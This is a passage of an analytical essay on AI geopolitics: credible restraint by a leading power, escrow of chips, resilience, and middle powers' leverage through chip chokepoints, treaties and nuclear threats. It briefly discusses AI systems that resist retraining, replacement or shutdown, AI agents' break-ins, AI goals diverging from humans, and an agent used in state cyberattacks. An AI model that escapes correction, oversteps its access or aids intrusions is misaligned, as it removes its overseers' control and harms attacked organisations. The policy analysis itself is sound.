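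A record of restraint would help make such a promise credible. CSIS also recommends "restraint", but means a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad. Such a policy might slowly build a reputation that supports the promise. But CSIS observed in January 2026 that American military operations seemed to be increasing, and the United States went to war with Iran the following month.

Congress could raise the penalty by giving itself more say over the use of force. A president who ignored Congress to launch a first strike would face more trouble at home than one who only broke a promise to China. The law would need careful wording to cover such a strike. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a first strike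 with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and take far less than a week.

They also suggest barring the defence secretary from hiding AI-derived weapons from most of Congress, which current rules allow for the most secret programmes. But a new rule for such weapons could convince rivals that the weapons were coming, and so increase the fear the rule was meant to reduce.

### Costs that an aggressive leader would also pay

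Patell and Guest test three other kinds of signal in the same game.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it exploits its advantage | Binding if the penalty is at least the value of dominance |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | No reassurance |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | No reassurance |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers them by keeping its promise | Binding if the deposit is at least the value of dominance |

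A state can prove its resolve by sinking costs, because a determined state will give up more than a bluffer to get its way. Sinking costs can't prove restraint in the same way, because an aggressive leading state would give up more than a restrained one. Suppose a war would leave the leading state worse off by 20, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive state. A restrained state would give up at most 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive state would give up as much as 120, because it would also gain dominance. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained one too.

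Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail for the same reason. Reducible costs, which work like a refundable deposit, must meet the same condition as tying hands, but they don't depend on whether voters or foreign governments would punish a broken promise.

These results assume that the leader's intentions stay the same. Let p be the chance that a restrained leader becomes aggressive before it gains its advantage. If the changed leader would break its promise, waiting costs the rival 100 × p on average, while attacking costs it 20. The rival therefore waits only if

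p ≤ 20 / 100,

or 20%. If the chance of such a change is 5% a year, the risk is about 19% after four years and 23% after five, so a promise that reassured the rival at first would stop doing so in the fifth year. A large enough penalty removes this problem, but it has to exceed what dominance would be worth to the most ambitious successor, not just to the president who made the promise.

### Devices that would enforce the promise

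A leading state could also try to make it impossible to exploit its lead. Patell and Guest call such a measure a foreclosure guarantee. It might ensure that AI systems lack dangerous capabilities or refuse to use them. If it worked, the state could not exploit its lead even if the gains from doing so grew or a more aggressive president took office.

One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. This is a weak signal because a developer can rewrite the document. For the promise to be a guarantee, developers would have to make their systems refuse forbidden requests every time, which nobody yet knows how to do. A rival state would also have to confirm that the model in use was the one it had inspected, since anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply train its refusals away. And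 it would have to rule out secret models, perhaps by tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

An AI that always refused to help with an attack could still contribute to one indirectly. It might invent a cheaper civilian rocket engine that engineers later used in a missile, or help build a successor that lacked the rule against helping. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass the rule on to the next. They warn that this would make AI harder to correct if something went wrong, and that somebody could use the same technique to make harmful rules permanent.

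Another proposal is escrow, in which the United States would hand assets to a third party and lose them if it exploited its lead. As with the deposit in the game, an aggressive leader could wait until it got the assets back before exploiting its lead. To avoid this, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host would never have to return the chips, and could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack. An aggressive United States would therefore have to seize the chips and strike its rival at the same time.

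Rivals would have to trust the host to defy a state that was about to dominate the world. The United States would have to keep sending new chips as the old ones became obsolete. A third country might also destroy the deposit, as Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf show. The chips would have to be worth as much as dominance, which seems impossible if dominance is worth close to what rivals fear. Patell and Guest suggest that prized historical artefacts might at least hold their value in an economy transformed by AI.

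AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends putting both sides' computing power at risk, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Its plan would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. That would leave less of a lead to exploit, so smaller penalties would be enough to back the remaining promises.

A third device is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need to know that nobody had tampered with it, that the United States was not building ordinary weapons as replacements, and that shields made up enough of the arsenal to matter. The shield would also have to identify attacks correctly, even if its owner faked one to unlock it or an enemy hid one to keep it locked. During negotiations, each side would have reason to propose triggers that it secretly knew how to fool.

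Geofencing, which disables a weapon inside a forbidden area, is easier to trust because it depends only on the weapon's location. Purely defensive weapons may not reassure a rival. A missile interceptor fires only at incoming missiles, but it makes a first strike safer for the attacker by stopping the retaliation. Active shields would therefore reassure a rival only if the leader also gave up the weapons it could use in a first strike.

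The last device, automatic degradation, would punish the country that installed it for attacking first. If sensors detected an American first strike, the device might cut power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was similar in that United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An enemy might fake an American attack to disable American forces. A way to cancel the punishment would reduce that danger, but an aggressive government could use it to avoid the punishment. The United States could also build new systems that the device did not cover.

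Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these more speculative devices today. Several modest measures together, such as a published rule for AI systems, chips held abroad and a stronger role for Congress, might reassure a rival more than any one of them. But combining them helps only if each makes exploiting the lead more damaging to the leader or less likely to succeed. Measures that burden the leader equally whether or not it exploits its lead would add almost nothing.

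### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes a different promise, in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, the reverse of MAIM. In the game, the rival would keep such a promise only while it expected to lose less by waiting than by fighting. Whether Beijing kept its pledge would therefore depend partly on what it expected Washington to do with a lead.

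Mazarr recognises that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises, so the pledge is only one of four parts of a strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium". The other three are good intelligence about foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. Resilience means protecting AI infrastructure from attack and preparing the rest of society with much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice in operating when systems fail.

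Resilience reduces the reassurance a rival needs. In the game, an attack always stops the leader, so the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance that the leader will exploit its advantage. If dispersed and hardened data centres halve the attack's chance of success, that threshold rises to 40%. If the rival is itself resilient enough to retaliate after an AI-enabled attack, dominance might be worth only 40 to an aggressive leader instead of 100, and a penalty of 40 would make the leader's promise binding. However, a rival that wrongly trusts a well-protected leader has little chance of stopping it.

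If superintelligence arrives as gradually and unevenly as Mazarr expects, the main dangers are separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to help build a pathogen or a system causing harm that nobody ordered. Sabotaging a rival's data centres would prevent few of these. Mazarr expected such incidents to begin within months, and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents later in 2026 are consistent with that. But the break-ins are little evidence of whether one state could suddenly pull far ahead, which is when promises not to exploit a lead matter most.

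Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy calls for resilience and for ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. It aims to keep American options open, so it gives rivals little assurance about what a stronger United States would do.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a later RAND strategy, "Freedom of Action", which goes further in this direction. It recommends preserving as many options as possible because nobody knows which path to superintelligence lies ahead. This is sensible under uncertainty, but it conflicts with restraint, which requires a government to give up options, including the option of exploiting its lead. The strategy does include technology for verifying possible agreements, which almost any believable form of restraint would need.

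### How much reassurance is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. They are probably right about the hardest case, in which a state is certain that its rival will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. But real governments are unlikely to be so certain, and Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could deliberately build trust.

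A rival expects ruin only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will gain it, and that the leader will exploit it. In the game, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance that all three are true is above 20%.

| Advantage is possible | Leader gains it | Leader exploits it | All three | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | Attacks |
| 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% | Just willing to wait |
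| 50% | 60% | 80% | 24% | Attacks |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 18% | Waits |

If the rival is sure about the first two, the leader has to reduce the rival's suspicion from 80% to 20%. If the rival has the doubts in the last two rows, a reduction to 60% is enough. The rival can then decide not to attack even though it still thinks the leader would probably exploit its advantage.

Chinese beliefs may make this possible. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) suggests that Chinese AI companies increasingly take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. A government with similar views would put a low number in the first column. Its views could change quickly, and the leader would then need much stronger measures than it had prepared.

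Even diplomacy might make enough difference when a rival is close to the threshold. Private assurances are easy to give, but regular meetings give a rival fresh evidence about whether intentions are changing. After Trump met Xi in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement also has little to do with restraint, since a human could order an attack designed by AI.

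Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger argument about verification. They doubt that states will quickly accept inspections without a pressing reason, and think the threat of sabotage provides one. The same inspectors could confirm that a leading state was keeping its promise, so threats and reassurance can support each other, as in Schelling's account of deterrence.

Partial reassurance is more likely to prevent missile strikes than to prevent sabotage. If covert sabotage worked as well as a strike but the rival lost only 2 by using it, instead of 20, the rival would use it whenever it saw more than a 2% chance of ruin. The reassured rival in the last row of the table would still sabotage the leader's project.

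Promises about intentions also don't reassure a rival that fears the leader will lose control of its AI. If the rival sees a 25% chance of that, and would lose 100 if it happened, it has reason to attack even if it completely trusts the leader's intentions. The same essay on China reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. It is unclear whether the article reflects official policy. If Chinese leaders share the fear, Washington would have to show both that its AI was safe and that its intentions were peaceful.

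The promise also needs to last only as long as the advantage. Chips held abroad for five years might satisfy a Chinese government that expected to catch up in three. Russia, whose AI programme is weak, could not expect to catch up and would need a much longer promise. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

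## How smaller states could alter the balance

Most countries can neither build superintelligence nor stop the United States or China from building it. But a few control something the two leaders need, or could do them serious harm. These are middle powers, states with significant economic, technical or military weight that cannot lead the AI race alone. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, lists Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among its examples.

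In June 2026, many of these governments learned how much they depend on Washington. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the American government told the company to cut off all foreign users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled its two best models for everyone. Washington later lifted the restriction, but allied governments had lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

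| Lever | Who holds it | Main cost of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment, chips and memory | The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea | Lost sales and American retaliation |
| Hosting data centres | The United Arab Emirates and other hosts | Lost investment |
| Cyberattacks | Any state with skilled staff and an open model | Retaliation, perhaps against the wrong state |
| Choosing a side | Nearly every state | Dependence on the chosen superpower |
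| Nuclear weapons | Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | Possible destruction |

### Chips and the machines that make them

Advanced AI chips depend on several steps that very few companies can perform. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal companies score 2,500. AI models score only about 1,150. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, scores 8,100 because Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of it. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174. Three companies make nearly all of it, and two of them are South Korean.

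The threat is that the supply of one of these inputs might stop. Akimitsu points out that a higher price for it would barely change the cost of the finished product.

A government might not control a company that operates or has its headquarters in its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, only one of which is in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with four positions on its territory and one linked to a Vietnamese company.

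The best test of this kind of leverage is *Challenges to Chokepoints*, for which Dylan, a Harvard researcher, interviewed former American and Dutch officials. Between 2022 and 2024, Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its second-best type of machine to China. Washington could have blocked the sales itself at any time, using a rule that lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. Several former officials thought it should have moved faster. The main reason they gave for waiting was to preserve the alliance, and none of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

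ASML itself depends on the United States. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its best machines, and ASML builds those machines under an American licence. One interviewee said that if the United States and the Netherlands sanctioned each other, "it's hard to see the Dutch winning out".

Dylan concludes that a middle power needs an asset that the leading power cannot easily replace, an embargo that would hurt the leading power more than the middle power, and the ability to withstand escalation. Suppose a Dutch embargo would make the United States lose 40 units and the Netherlands 30. The embargo alone would favor the Dutch, but if Washington responded with financial or trade measures that made them lose another 30, they would lose 60 to inflict a loss of 40.

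This is strong evidence about ordinary trade disputes between friendly states, but weaker evidence about a government that feared for its survival, because such a government might accept the loss. Moreover, the dispute was about sales to China, and the Dutch never threatened to cut off American customers.

An embargo would also work slowly. ASML makes about 70 of its most advanced machines a year. If chipmakers already had 300, a year without deliveries would leave them with 19% fewer than they would otherwise have had, and three years would leave them with 41% fewer. Withdrawing the engineers who maintain the machines would reduce chip production sooner, but chips already in data centres would keep working. If a project could finish in 18 months with new chips and in two years without them, an embargo would delay it by only six months.

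This leverage may not last either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas and another that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Akimitsu finds that even China's dominance of critical minerals comes mostly from refining capacity that other countries could build.

### Hosting data centres

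A government can cut the power to a data centre on its territory or seize the chips inside, but this usually gives it only a little influence over the owner. If a developer has a tenth of its computing power in one country and loses access to that tenth, work that would have taken two years takes about 27 months. The host country loses the investment and frightens away other companies.

Hosting data centres may be more useful as part of a trade. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers build secure data centres with leading AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the companies' models. The companies would gain some protection from their own government. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that most states could control how they run AI, even though they cannot afford to train the best models. But a foreign developer, or its government, could still withhold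 the next version.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in this direction. Chatham House, a British research institute, calls it a valued American partner rather than a vassal, even though it depends on American technology. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres there show that hosting them can also make a country a target.

### Hacking with open models

AI reduces the number of skilled people a state needs for a cyberattack. In September 2025, Anthropic detected that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. A company can block such users from a model it hosts, but not from an open model they have already downloaded.

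British and American government testers assessed one of these, China's Kimi K3, in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a 32-step break-in to a simulated, weakly defended corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On 41 harder tests, it never achieved the most serious kind of breach, while the best closed models averaged 20. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have got less help from them.

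A 10% success rate could still be enough for a patient attacker. If attempts were independent, 22 of them would have a 90% chance of producing at least one success. In practice, failed attempts alert defenders, and a leading AI company should be much better protected than the simulated one.

In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) expect "good-enough" AI to let smaller states disrupt or deter larger ones. They note that a cyberweapon often works only until the victim fixes the weakness it exploits. A small state might therefore manage one damaging attack and then have nothing left to threaten with, while its larger rival would have better AI to retaliate with.

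The spread of these tools would also make a saboteur even harder to identify, because there would be more suspects.

### Choosing a side

A middle power can also support one superpower or the other. Chatham House sees benefits in this, because the middle power gets advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it. But the middle power has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

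*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* calls the extreme version of this choice the "Vassal's Wager", in which a state backs one superpower and hopes that it wins the race to superintelligence. The wager succeeds only if the patron wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a catastrophic war, and then respects the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist it.

Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding war and an 80% chance that the winner keeps control. The patron has a 60% chance of winning, and would then respect its ally's sovereignty with 70% probability. The other superpower would respect it with only 20% probability. The ally's chance of keeping its independence is

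0.8 × 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.32.

If the state had stayed neutral, and either winner would have respected its sovereignty with 40% probability, its chance of remaining sovereign would have been about 26%. Allying with one competitor can therefore be reasonable for a single state even though it will probably fail. The alliance does not reduce the risks of war and loss of control, which account for much of the danger, and an ally that supplies its patron with chips may increase those risks by speeding up the race.

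Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes how South Korea, Singapore and India try to avoid choosing sides by delaying commitments, aligning with different powers on different issues and mediating between competing rules. The United States and China cannot easily check each other's AI, so a country that both trusted could gain influence by certifying their systems.

Hedging is becoming harder, however. In August, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a draft American letter to 35 countries that had signed American-led AI agreements. The letter warned them that they could not also join China's rival framework.

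### Why more players cut both ways

Suppose several states each have an independent 10% chance of interfering with a dangerous AI project. With five states, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten, it is 65%. In the earlier deterrence calculation, it took a 40% chance of punishment to deter a state that expected to lose 30 by holding back. Five states with a 10% chance each could therefore deter it together, though none could alone.

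The risk of a mistaken attack likewise grows with the number of states. If each state has a 2% chance of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the chance that at least one will do so is 10% with five states and 18% with ten.

Adding states can even make the average attack less accurate. Suppose 5% of projects are dangerous. A single state would attack about four harmless projects for every dangerous one, while ten states would attack more than five. This happens because a second attack on the same dangerous project adds little, while the chance that some state attacks a harmless project rises almost in proportion to the number of states.

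All this assumes that each state acts on its own fears. Perhaps each would rather let another bear the cost. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Every state gains b if anyone stops the project, but the one that acts pays c. In the symmetric equilibrium, a state is indifferent between acting and waiting, which requires the chance that none of the others acts to equal c / b. The chance that nobody acts at all is then

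(c / b)^(n / (n − 1)),

where n is the number of states. The last column of the table takes the cost to be one fifth of the benefit.

| States | At least one acts, if each has a 10% chance | At least one attacks a harmless project, if each has a 2% chance | Nobody acts in the volunteer's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 13% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 17% |

Each state acts 80% of the time when there are two states, but only 16% of the time when there are ten. The larger number of states doesn't fully offset this drop, so the chance that at least one acts is somewhat lower with ten. States that cannot coordinate may also happen to act at the same time. With five such states, two or more act more than half the time, and the target could easily mistake this for a planned campaign.

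The loss a state expects from acting matters more than the number of states. If fear of American or Chinese retaliation raises that loss from one fifth of the benefit to three fifths, the chance that none of five states acts rises from 13% to 53%. A coalition could help by agreeing in advance who will act and sharing the loss.

### A treaty among middle powers

In 2025, the group that named the Vassal's Wager proposed a coalition of this kind. Its members would try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and would not wait for the superpowers to join. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country's research became more dangerous, they would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed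 attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. The countries with the strongest position in chips would not, because their populations are too small. India's decision could therefore matter more to the treaty than its place in the chip supply chain suggests.

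The treaty addresses the volunteer's dilemma because members act at the same time and share the retaliation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve their freedom of choice by acting together, though none can match the leaders alone. MIRI believes that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could enforce limits on superintelligence without every country taking part.

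One objection to the treaty is that Washington would pressure its members one at a time. The treaty's supporters suggest heavy penalties for leaving, but a government might fear American tariffs more.

How much defection matters depends on what the members supply. Suppose three countries each have an independent 50% chance of resisting American pressure. If each makes a different part that nobody else can make, any one of them can stop production by resisting, and there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If all three make the same part, any one that gives in can supply the customer, so production stops only if all three resist, which has a 13% chance. Lithography machines and advanced packaging are close to the first case. Memory is closer to the second, and one of its three makers is American.

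Timing is a harder problem. If American or Chinese leaders think superintelligence is two to five years away, they may accept enormous economic losses to get it. Middle powers would have the most influence before leaders reach that point, but their own leaders may not yet be worried enough to use it. As the treaty's supporters argue, even a partial embargo could gain time for stronger measures, though these include attacks on a nuclear power.

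*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) also recommends acting before the outcome is clear. It considers four futures, which differ in how fast AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. A position in the supply chain is valuable in almost all of them, and most valuable when progress is fast and the gap is large. That is also when Washington has the most reason to restrict access. Unlike the treaty, this strategy does not require middle powers to stop anyone's AI project.

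### Trading support for access

Forethought's 2026 plan relies on the United States needing its allies to stay ahead of China. Middle powers would offer chips, investment and diplomatic support. In return, they would ask for frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refused, they would turn to China.

The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of the plan. The Dutch case shows that the United States can restrict foreign companies from selling China equipment that contains American technology. To sell China their best machines, middle powers would have to defy those controls while still depending on American parts. A threat to support China diplomatically or buy Chinese AI is more believable, because Washington cannot block either as easily.

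Allies would also worry that the United States might break the bargain once it had superintelligence and no longer needed them. Forethought suggests giving them "kill switches", a way to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. This would be a version of MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by threat of sabotage, with allies making the threat. The kill switches would have to be in place before the United States could dominate without allied help.

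As a second safeguard, middle powers would demand that superintelligence refuse to help the United States crush them. Forethought acknowledges that this would require the United States to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy its data centres, which would mean permanently handing a great deal of power to a machine. Forethought compares verifying this to predicting who would win a civil war.

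The plan could also do harm if it worked. Forethought acknowledges that having more strong states could mean more wars and more pressure to race, and would make it harder to control weapons that favour the attacker. However, several independent democracies would provide some protection if American politics failed.

### Putting computing power under several governments

A more ambitious proposal would concentrate most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites under an international organisation. Participating governments could monitor the work there and use shared off-switches to halt it if it became too dangerous. In extreme cases, one government could intervene alone.

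The risk of mistakenly using a shared switch depends on how many governments must agree to use it. Suppose five governments each have a 10% chance of wanting to shut down a harmless project and an 80% chance of wanting to shut down a dangerous one. If any one of them can use the switch, the harmless project is shut down 41% of the time. If three must agree, they shut down the harmless project less than 1% of the time and the dangerous one 94% of the time. Majority rule therefore avoids most of the mistaken shutdowns that come with more players.

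The vote works only if the five governments judge independently. If they all relied on the same faulty American report, three votes would be no better than one. A superpower could also pressure three of the five, or act before they had finished deliberating. If one government kept the right to intervene alone, much of the danger that the vote removes would return.

The proposal would first require the United States and China to give up control of their most valuable computers. Its supporters hope European states could make this more attractive by announcing early, and somewhat vaguely, what they would do to stop a dangerous project. But without serious backing, a French or British threat is unlikely to persuade the United States to hand over its computers.

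### When a weak state's nuclear threat is believable

North Korea's threat to use nuclear weapons against an invader is believable because its leaders would probably lose everything anyway. A threat to start a nuclear war over an American training run would be much less believable. Suppose its leaders count both conquest and nuclear war as losses of 100, and see a 20% chance that American superintelligence would be as bad as conquest. Their critical risk, the highest chance of nuclear war they would accept rather than give way, is then 100% against an invasion but only 20% against the training run. A weak state may also have few military steps between a protest and a nuclear launch, which makes it hard to threaten an action that carries only a 20% risk of nuclear war.

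Weak states often resist strong ones. Phil Haun reports in *Coercion, Survival, and War* that much weaker states have resisted US coercion in half the cases since the Second World War, and that half of those cases ended only in war. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains this resistance by concern for reputation. Giving in may invite further demands, and a powerful challenger tends to underestimate how much that worries the weaker state.

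For example, suppose a middle power would lose 10 by meeting a demand, and expects four more like it if it gives way. It fights if it expects to lose 40 in a war, because that is less than the total loss of 50 from giving way. The challenger counts only the first 10 and is surprised. Sechser illustrates the argument with Finland, which refused Soviet demands for territory in 1939 and was soon at war. Challengers can avoid this by asking for less or offering something in return. The Dutch, who gave way over ASML, had less reason to expect endless demands from an ally.

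A weak nuclear state can also use its weapons to alarm a superpower, usually the United States, into intervening on its behalf. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this a "catalytic" strategy, and MIT News' *The varieties of nuclear strategy* gives Israel in the 1970s and Pakistan in the late 1980s as his examples. If a regional nuclear war would harm the superpower ten times as much as intervening would, the superpower should intervene once it sees more than a 10% chance of nuclear use. The threat can therefore work even if the superpower thinks it is probably a bluff.

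A state that feared a Chinese AI project might use this tactic to get help from Washington. The tactic would be less useful against an American project, because only China would be strong enough to help, and it might not want to.

Narang (2013) argues in *What Does it Take to Deter?* that simply having nuclear weapons achieves little. Small arsenals did little to deter attacks, and even a secure ability to retaliate did not prevent intense conventional conflict. The exception was threatening to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack, as France did in the Cold War and Pakistan does now. To make that threat believable, a government may let military commanders launch without further orders, which also makes accidental or unauthorised use more likely. A middle power that wanted to deter attacks on its chip factories or data centres would face the same trade-off.

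Even this strategy has limits. Perry World House notes that India carried out air strikes deep inside Pakistan in May 2025. Pakistan's weapons did not prevent the fighting, though they may have helped to contain it, since it ended within days.

France has recently changed its nuclear policy more than any other middle power. CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026) explains that in March President Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992. France has about 290 and will no longer publish the number. One reason for the increase is the spread of missile defences. If a rival's defences improve from stopping 80% of warheads to stopping 90%, France needs twice as many to get the same number through. AI that improved missile defences would add to the pressure to build more warheads.

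Macron also introduced "forward deterrence", under which France may temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to allied countries. France named Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark as partners. It will consider their interests when defining its own, but the French president alone will decide whether to use the weapons. French doctrine also allows for a single nuclear warning before an all-out strike.

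France did not announce this policy in response to AI and has not threatened anyone's AI project. The policy might make a partner such as the Netherlands less vulnerable to Russian threats. It would not protect ASML from American export controls, since nobody would believe France would risk nuclear war over a trade dispute with the United States.
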